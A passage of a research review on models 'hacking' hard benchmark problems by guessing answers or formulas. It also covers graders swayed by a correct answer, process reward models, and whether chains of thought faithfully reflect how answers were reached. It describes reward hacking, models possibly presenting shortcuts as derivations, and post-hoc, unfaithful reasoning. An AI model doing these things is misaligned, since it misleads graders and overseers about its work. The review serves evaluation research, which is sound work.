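Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on its role in the solution. In one chemistry problem, a model derived an equation for the mass of an unknown metal, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives, so its solution was clean. In another, a model produced thallium sulfate from memory and checked that it was 81% metal, as the problem required. This solution was a hack because the model never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

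The researchers describe five types of shortcut and a residual category. The last column of the table shows separately whether the reasoning is enough to establish the answer.

| Type | Example | Does the reasoning establish the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Finding six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near its sixth root | Yes, if the calculations are correct |
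| Enumeration | Trying possible answers in turn and stopping at the first that fits | Only if no other answer could fit |
| Pattern guessing | Finding a formula that matches the first few terms of a sequence and assuming it always holds | No |
| Formula guessing | Stating a formula for the longest round trip through points on a circle and checking it for 4, 6 and 8 points | Only if the formula is a known result |
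| Answer guessing | Remembering thallium sulfate and checking one figure | Not until the alternatives are ruled out |

Checking individual steps for mistakes is a poor way to detect hacking, because a numerical search can be free of mistakes and a legitimate derivation can contain a slip that does not affect the answer. When Ren and colleagues tried a step-by-step checker, it found no errors in 15% of the hacked solutions and reported errors in 53% of the clean ones.

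### How often models took shortcuts

To measure hacking, the researchers first had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions as hacked or clean. The specialists did not know which model had written each solution. They labeled 35% as hacked, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this is not an estimate of how common hacking is.

The researchers then used these labels to develop an automatic judge, a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model the problem and the solution but not the official answer, which reduces the risk of bias towards solutions with correct answers. The panel flagged a solution as hacked if at least two models classified it that way. No model judged its own solutions, so flagging one of those required both of the other models.

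The main test covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. The panel flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the HLE solutions, compared with 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of hacking covers only those with correct answers.

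Part of this rise reflects which models took each test. Only leading models took the easy problems, while weaker models such as GPT-4.1 also took the harder sets. For the strongest current version in each family, the hacking rate still rose with difficulty, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

To adjust the scores, the researchers counted only answers that were both correct and not flagged. They call this derivation-adjusted accuracy:

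adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged).

For GPT-5.5, this is 0.481 × (1 − 0.210) = 0.380, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
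| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. But each model contributed only about 320 solutions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure of 8.2%, the lowest of the eleven, is also kept down by the stricter rule for flagging panel members' solutions, which required both of the other judges to agree.

Difficulty alone does not explain the rate of hacking, which was 42% on HLE mathematics but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer matters, because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. They also suggest, without testing it, that models learn to take shortcuts when training rewards them only for a correct final answer.

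### When an unintended method is valid

The prime-number problem is the researchers' main example of hacking. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied sets of six primes near it until one gave the right product.

Ren and colleagues consider this a hack because the search replaces the number theory that the problem was designed to test, and because the model only checked that its answer gave the right product. But if the six numbers are prime, that check is enough, because every whole number greater than 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order.

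The solution therefore does not meet the third part of the researchers' own definition, because its reasoning establishes the answer. It may still have avoided using the ability that the problem was designed to test. A score based on such solutions would be poor evidence of skill in number theory. But the argument is valid, and it also fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as a search through intermediate steps that stops when it meets a goal.

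The argument holds only if the model actually carried out the search's checks and did the calculations correctly. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked thoroughly that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1,867.

When a model guesses a formula, its argument can still be sound if the formula is correct and the model applies it properly, but the derivation is missing. For example, one physics question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, and a model wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola. Scientists often cite known results instead of deriving them, but this question was meant to test the derivation.

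Pattern guessing is a clearer failure of reasoning, because a formula can match the first six terms of a sequence and fail on the seventh. Answer guessing is a similar failure when the model doesn't rule out other possible answers.

So a high rate of hacking does not mean that the same share of answers came from invalid arguments. But conclusive searches like the one for primes are probably a minority. Among 682 flagged solutions, numerical search and enumeration made up about 11%, while formula and answer guessing made up about 72%. These shares are rough, because the specialists and the first version of the judge assigned the same type to only 48% of the solutions that both labeled as hacked.

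### How far the judge can be trusted

The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of the solutions. Labeling every solution clean would have matched the specialists' judgments on about 65%. The panel did much better than this rule in mathematics (80% against 54%) but slightly worse in chemistry (65% against 67%), so the chemistry results are weak evidence about individual solutions.

The panel missed 39% of the solutions that the specialists considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. In the labelled sample this is true, with 40 misses and 32 false alarms. But the balance depends on how common hacking is. If the true share of hacked solutions is *t*, the panel should flag a share of

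0.61*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*).

This equals *t* when *t* is about 0.30. Below that, the panel overstates the rate because there are so many clean solutions that false alarms outnumber misses.

Several of the best models are in this range. The panel flagged 22.0% of GPT-5.5's solutions, counting both right and wrong answers. With these error rates, the true figure would be about 12%. If the same error rates apply to its correct answers, its adjusted accuracy would be about 44% instead of 38%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the panel flagged 38% of solutions, and the corrected figure would be about 48%.

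However, the panel's error rates cannot be the same for every set of solutions. If it always flagged 17% of clean solutions, it would flag at least 17% of any set, but it flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions and 12.3% of Kimi-K3's. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on those solutions, so the corrected figures above are illustrations, not reliable estimates.

The measured false-alarm rate of 17% could be too low or too high. All 300 labelled solutions came from the three models on the panel, so each was judged by the other two, and both had to agree to flag it. Solutions from other models need only two votes out of three, which should produce fewer misses but more false alarms. But the labelled sample contained an unusually large share of suspicious-looking solutions. Clean solutions that look suspicious are easier to flag by mistake, so the false-alarm rate in the full set may be lower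 than 17%.

Ren and colleagues also corrected the estimated hacking rate to account for this sampling, using the first version of their judge. They calculated how often the specialists found hacking in flagged and unflagged solutions. For the three panel models, the correction raised the estimate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry, which supports the claim that the judge undercounts.

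But this correction also assumes that the rates carry over from one set of problems to another. The specialists found hacking in 21% of the solutions that the first judge had passed. If that rate held for the easy problems, at least a fifth of their solutions would be hacked, which is hard to believe. Only one specialist labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often two specialists would agree. The evidence that hacking occurs is strong, but it does not show whether the reported rates for the best models are too low or too high.

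### Forbidding the shortcuts

A model that can derive an answer but takes a shortcut because it is easier should derive the answer when told not to take shortcuts. If it can't derive the answer, its score should fall. To test this, the researchers gave the three panel models competition and HLE problems with four instructions against shortcuts. All four let the model write that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table shows the ordinary prompt and two of these instructions.

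| Prompt | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explain how the solution will be graded, allow complete searches | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Name the method first, then mark each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Ren and colleagues argue that because adjusted accuracy hardly changed, most of the lost score had come from shortcuts that the models could not replace with a derivation. The results from the milder instruction give this some support, since it cut the share of flagged solutions almost in half while adjusted accuracy stayed about the same.

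The strictest instruction lowered accuracy more, by 8.2 percentage points. Flagged answers made up 4.8 points of that loss, and answers that counted as properly derived made up the other 3.4. So about 40% of the loss came from the kind of solution the instruction was meant to encourage. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for most of this, with its adjusted accuracy falling from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

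Most of the refusals replaced wrong answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 58.5% under the ordinary prompt to 44.2% under the strictest instruction. The ordinary prompt did not offer the option to decline, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that option from the effect of the ban on shortcuts.

The fall in flagged solutions could also be partly due to a change in how models present their solutions. Because the instructions describe what the judge checks for, a model might find an answer by a shortcut and then write it up as a derivation.

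Some models could derive answers that they would otherwise have reached by a shortcut. On competition mathematics, an instruction to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Chance may explain some of this small increase, but a model that takes a shortcut on one attempt may still be able to solve the problem properly.

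## Whether graders notice bad reasoning behind a right answer

A grader can mark every step of a solution as well as its answer, instead of looking for shortcuts as Ren and colleagues' panel did. Having people do this is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model. The method works only if the grader judges the steps on their merits, because a grader that passes weak steps whenever the answer is right adds little to checking the answer alone.

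### How often right answers come with faulty working

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level training look for the first error in solutions by twelve open-weight models. Among 1,700 solutions with right answers, the share with a faulty step rose with difficulty, from 3.5% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, and to 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. A missing justification could count as an error. The researchers kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on it, and so discarded about 30%.

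*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive as a right answer with flawed reasoning. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps, such as "Simplify the formula", and gave the right answer, 245, without carrying out any of them. In another, a model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its answer was still right because the whole-number part of both is 3.

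The researchers tested whether extra attempts would close the gap between the automatic score and the score after human checking. They had models write up to 256 solutions to each problem and used a second model to pick the best. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts, but the gap remained.

False positives inflated another measure, pass@N, even more. It counts a problem as solved if any of *N* attempts gives the right answer. The answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, its expected score would be

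1 − 0.999<sup>256</sup> ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

Both studies used models from 2024, and Wang and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for right answers only. Four annotators examined its solutions to 170 problems and sorted the false positives into six types.

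| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing a rule for 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that it always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing *x* = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
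| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These faults differ in seriousness. Someone who forgets to check for zero may understand the problem well, while cancelling the 6s is not a valid method. In one of the model's own coincidences, it had to find where a point started before going through the same transformation six times, but it undid the transformation only twice. Its answer was right because applying this transformation twice returns any point to where it started.

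To investigate the miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones. It was for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized many of these answers. It might also have done part of the calculation without writing it down, and they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

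Stronger models also produced false positives. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by faulty reasoning, annotators found faults in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these problems because models tend to reason badly on them, so the rates would be lower on ordinary problems.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. They trained a small grader to apply the rubrics, then used its scores as the reward instead of rewarding right answers. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer.

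On the 2024 AIME problems, the share with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% for the first model to 62.6% for the second. The reported gaps between this measure and ordinary pass@1,024, which counts any right answer, imply that the ordinary scores were about 58% and 84%. Random guessing would score 64% on pass@1,024, so the first model's 58% is almost no evidence about its reasoning.

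Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were sound, so the trained model might have learned to produce solutions that Gemini accepts rather than to reason better. The researchers compared Gemini's judgements with human judgements on 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 that people considered flawed, and the results were similar for models trained with and without rubrics. It also rejected 93 of the 555 that people accepted. The annotators could consult language models, so their judgements may not have been fully independent.

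### Flawed solutions with the answer left intact

Gemini's 97% detection rate suggests that a right answer need not sway a grader. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this more directly and got much worse results from most models. They built a set of 1,001 solutions called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) by damaging correct solutions in four ways while keeping the answer:

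- **Missing premise:** they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information nobody has given.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** they deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** they had a language model replace the solution with impressive-sounding text that assumes the answer.

One control set had 861 solutions with sound reasoning and right answers, and the other had 861 with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. A grader that only checked the answer would do well on both controls and fail on VAIR.

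Nine reasoning models solved the original problems and graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 for flawless work. Any lower grade for a flawed solution counted as detecting the flaw. The researchers also recruited 195 people in the United States with at least a high-school education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same instructions and examples as the models.

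The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems and detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. People solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 80.3% of those flawed solutions. The table shows the VAIR results for people and some of the models. The last column is an added calculation of d′, with flawless solutions as the valid arguments and VAIR solutions as the invalid ones.

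| Grader | Flaws detected on VAIR | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 2.3–2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 2.1–2.6 |
| People | 74.5% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 1.4–1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 1.4–1.9 |
| o1 | 25.2% | 0.6–1.2 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize the gap between solving and grading scores, which was 6.3 percentage points for people and more than 40 for GPT-5. But solving and grading scores are not on the same scale. A grader who picked one of the four grades at random would give less than full marks to 75% of flawed solutions, about as many as the people did, while random guessing would solve almost none of the problems.

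The detection rate has to be read alongside how often flawless solutions got full marks. People gave full marks to only 83.1% of them, while the models' rates ranged from 90.5% to 96.6%, so each model's d′ is a range. Measured by d′, GPT-5 told flawed from flawless solutions about as well as people did. Much of people's 23-point lead in detection came from stricter grading.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Pooling answers from many people can lower d′, as it did in the studies of belief bias, so the typical person's d′ may have been above 1.6. But people graded only solutions to grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to competition problems, where the models did worse.

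### Which flaws should cost marks

The models usually detected circular reasoning, but many did badly on shuffled steps and all did badly on missing ones. In one solution with a missing step, Henry makes a 60-mile bicycle trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap but assumed the student had done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks.

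Many teachers would also accept a solution that skips a step. The people in the study scored near chance on this type. The marking scheme mentioned "logical leaps", but none of the six graded examples in the instructions showed a skipped step. Low scores here may reflect a different standard for how much a solution must spell out.

The shuffled solutions are also debatable. They keep all the original statements, which together establish the answer, but some steps use results that appear only later. The instructions included an example of a shuffled solution, with a grade of 1. A model that gave such a solution full marks failed to follow the instructions, but it may still have understood how the steps fitted together.

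Missing and shuffled steps can't account for all the flaws that o1 missed. VAIR has 487 solutions of these two types, 228 with a missing step and 259 with shuffled steps. GPT-5 missed about 484 flaws, so they could all be of these types. But o1 missed about 749, so it must have given full marks to at least about 262 of the 514 solutions with circular reasoning or an invented premise, flaws that are much harder to excuse.

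### Whether the right answer sways the grader

Sun and colleagues argue that the models have an answer confirmation bias. A model works out the answer, and when the solution's answer matches, it accepts the reasoning too readily. The researchers looked for evidence of this in the models' chains of thought and activations.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the grading models' chains of thought. On a substantial share of VAIR solutions, the grading model solved the problem itself and compared answers instead of following the student's steps. Models also overlooked flaws or invented justifications for them, but rarely did so when the answer was wrong. Claude's classifications matched human ones in about three-quarters of 100 cases. For some commercial models, the researchers had only summaries of the chains of thought.

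Some of the supposed excuses are debatable. In one question, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites invented principles, but it also points out that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that this amounts to the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. The student never wrote the equation, but the condition is correct and determines the answer.

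The other two analyses required access to activations, so the researchers used four open-weight models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had graded as sound. The researchers concluded that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

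The probe might instead have learned to predict the model's verdict. That verdict was correct in every training example, so predicting it would have worked as well as predicting validity. Such a probe would fail on exactly the solutions the model misjudged.

A second probe, also trained on the fooled cases, did little better than chance on them overall. In a breakdown by type, however, a probe identified 84% of shuffled solutions as flawed, although GPT-oss-20B itself rejected only 23%. These results are hard to reconcile, but the second suggests that the model often detected the disorder without treating it as an error.

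The researchers then used activation patching to change the model's internal representation of the answer. They took VAIR solutions that a model had misjudged and added one to each whole-number answer. They recorded the model's activations at this wrong answer and inserted them while the model read the original solution. Doing this at every layer reversed 52% to 86% of the mistaken verdicts, depending on the model. The reasoning was the same in both versions, so the answer must have affected the verdict.

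However, a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection, so an unbiased grader that had missed the original flaw would also change its verdict. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected the patched solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its quoted explanation did not mention the empty reasoning. Removing the answer would be a better control because the grader would then have only the steps to judge.

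Patching also left nearly half of Qwen3-4B's mistaken verdicts unchanged, and a right answer cannot explain those. The study is therefore strong evidence that several leading models give full marks to solutions they were told to mark down, but weaker evidence that the right answer keeps them from noticing the flaws.

### Graders trained to score each step

A process reward model is trained specifically to score the steps of a solution. Developers use its scores to choose among solutions or as rewards when training another model. The reward model's own training examples need a label for each step, and paying people to write the labels is expensive.

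A common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this measures whether a model can still get the right answer after the step, which a good model may do by correcting a mistake. The method therefore labels some faulty steps as correct.

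The researchers trained one grader on 860,000 solutions labelled this way and another on 264,000 labelled by people. They tested both on ProcessBench, combining accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into a score out of 100. The grader trained on human labels scored 56.5, and the other 40.1.

They also tested process reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty steps. The models had to find the first error, which is harder than rejecting the solution. Every publicly available model they compared with their own found fewer than half of the errors on average. Their best model, trained only on examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a language model agreed about the error, averaged 58.1% across the four sets of problems. That average gives the seven grade-school solutions as much weight as the 259 olympiad ones, and counting every solution equally raises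 it to about 66%.

Some of these models were meant to score steps but had come to depend on the answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of the solutions examined. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers choosing models by how well they identify solutions with right answers.

Sun and colleagues used VAIR to test the smaller of the two graders released by Zhang and colleagues. It detected 67.8% of the flawed solutions that had correct answers, compared with 93.8% when the answer was wrong. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. Its overall detection rate is higher than GPT-5's, but it also rejected about a fifth of the flawless solutions, so its d′ is only 1.3.

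Using models as graders can therefore make scores depend on the final answer again, which it was meant to prevent. If developers train a model on these scores, solutions with faulty reasoning but right answers can still earn a high reward. Hiding the official answer from the graders, as Ren and colleagues did with their panel, only partly helps, because a strong grader can solve the problem itself.

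The grader's instructions may affect whether it notices bad reasoning. In Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97% of the flawed solutions when it was given descriptions of six kinds of error and asked why the answer was right despite them. Those errors arose naturally, so they may also have been easier to detect than VAIR's missing and shuffled steps. Separate graders can also check for different faults. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used one judge for the answer and four for particular kinds of faulty step, and their verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

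## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A grader that judged every step correctly could show that a written argument is valid, but not that the argument led the model to its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Validity and faithfulness can each occur without the other.

Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to a competition problem is 104 and then writes out a valid derivation. It would have answered 104 whatever it had written, so the derivation did not produce the answer. Written reasoning can also describe the model's method faithfully when that method is invalid, as when a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s and writes that it did so.

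*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. To test for this, researchers cut a chain of thought short and ask the model for its answer. If the answer is the same as the one given after the full chain, the steps that were cut probably did not produce that answer.

### Asking opposite questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models for unfaithful reasoning on 4,834 pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong.

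One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. One of these responses explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, the model wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these responses gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A bias towards answering "no" would explain both answers, but neither explanation mentions one.

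The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their data was still ambiguous, which could account for every unfaithful pair in the best models. Claude's rate of 0.04% is also low partly because Claude declined to answer 27% of the questions at least once in ten attempts. With a larger thinking budget, it declined less often and its rate was slightly higher.

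A model may also recall different facts when the order of the names changes. This could explain the pairs in which a model gave, say, two different release dates for the same film. But in about 18% of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts and argued differently, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

The test also misses any unfaithful reasoning that does not cause an error. A model that recalled both answers and then made up a justification for each would pass.

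To study correct answers, Arcuschin and colleagues examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*<sup>*n*</sup> + 3*b*<sup>*n*</sup> = 4*c*<sup>*n*</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one combination of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, *n* = 1, was right, but in a separate conversation the same model judged the step ruling out the other values to be invalid.

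This text is clearly invalid, but the evidence that it is also unfaithful is weaker, because a model may recognize a fault when asked about it without having detected it while writing. For each of the three developers in this test, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary model.

### Altering and removing steps

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked the model for its answer straight after that step, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

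score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

The second measurement helps because a model may have more than one way to get the same result. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, so the step counts as having an effect even though the model could reach the answer without it.

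On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like careful checking. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

However, the score can understate the importance of early steps. If a model has to answer after the third of twenty steps, it may have little chance of giving its eventual answer whether or not that step is intact. The step would then score close to zero even if all the later steps depended on it.

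Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly made it less accurate. But the remaining text could still contain results that the model had worked out in the deleted steps. A better test is whether a model can still solve problems when it leaves such steps out of its own solutions. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still solved 88% of the MATH problems, while its average chain fell from 732 to 488 tokens (a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as 66%). At least some of the text was therefore unnecessary.

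Unnecessary steps can also follow useful ones. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer often settles in a single step, well before the chain of thought ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The steps before that point may still have produced the answer.

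### Training on the wrong text

Kambhampati's group trained models on text that could not describe a route to the answer. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues taught small models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples had a maze, a trace and a correct path.

The trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total of steps from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program could therefore check every line of a trace. For other models, the researchers paired each maze with the trace from a different maze.

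| Type of maze | Trace in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Loops possible | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Loops possible | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well on these mazes as models trained on correct traces. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths only. In the model trained on correct traces for mazes that could have loops, the share of paths that were correct rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

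The experiment shows that text can raise accuracy without containing any information about the problem. It does not show that the models trained on the right traces did not use them, because only training on swapped traces rewards a model for finding the path without using the trace's content. To find out whether a model uses a trace, researchers would have to alter the trace and see whether the path changes.

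Irrelevant text might help because it gives a model more computation before it has to answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots. The task was to decide whether any three items in a list of digit sequences added up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. A 34-million-parameter model learned to do this perfectly with the dots but had low accuracy without them. It needed training that included worked examples whose steps did not depend on one another. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary benchmarks.

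Some newer models benefit without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations and did not let it write any working. Its accuracy was 31% when it answered immediately and 61% when dots came between the question and the answer.

Dots cannot replace every kind of written step. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Extra dots let it do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence in which each calculation depends on the one before. A result the model writes down becomes new input, so the next calculation can start from it.

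### Whether the text prompts retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text before the answer makes a suitable answer more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog someone's memory, but the text doesn't have to describe the steps that lead to the answer. A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that the training text may help because it follows a consistent pattern rather than because of its meaning.

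This could explain why irrelevant traces help and why many steps have no effect. But the maze results are weak evidence for retrieval in particular. A model cannot have memorized the path through a newly generated maze, so it must compute at least part of it. Extra computation explains the benefit of swapped traces at least as well as a memory prompt does.

The maze results also may not apply widely, because the main models were tiny and learned only one task. Valmeekam and colleagues report similar results after training an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes, but that model is also small. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that failures of small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

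Bubeck rejected Kambhampati's view and said that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He cited the published chain of thought for the unit distance problem as evidence. The published text is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot use it to test whether the original chain of thought was faithful.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, suggests thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. A model can write down results it needs later without recording everything that influenced it. If this is right, the text should matter most when a problem is too long to solve without notes.

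### When a model needs the text

Several experiments support this prediction. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when a model's final answer became detectable. At successive points in the chain of thought, they predicted the answer from the model's activations and also made the model answer immediately. They used a second language model to check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

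On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, DeepSeek-R1's answer could be predicted from its activations long before it could be predicted from its written reasoning. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the two predictions improved at nearly the same rate. The average difference between the rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227. Larger models also tended to settle on their MMLU answers earlier, so whether a model needs the written reasoning depends on the model as well as the question.

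In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving problems that take people about three minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Another language model estimated some of the human times, so the three-minute figure is approximate. Even so, a model of this kind would be unlikely to solve, without writing anything down, a problem that takes people an hour.

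Nwadike and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such a limit. A single pass through a fixed number of layers is not expected to handle problems that require more and more successive steps.

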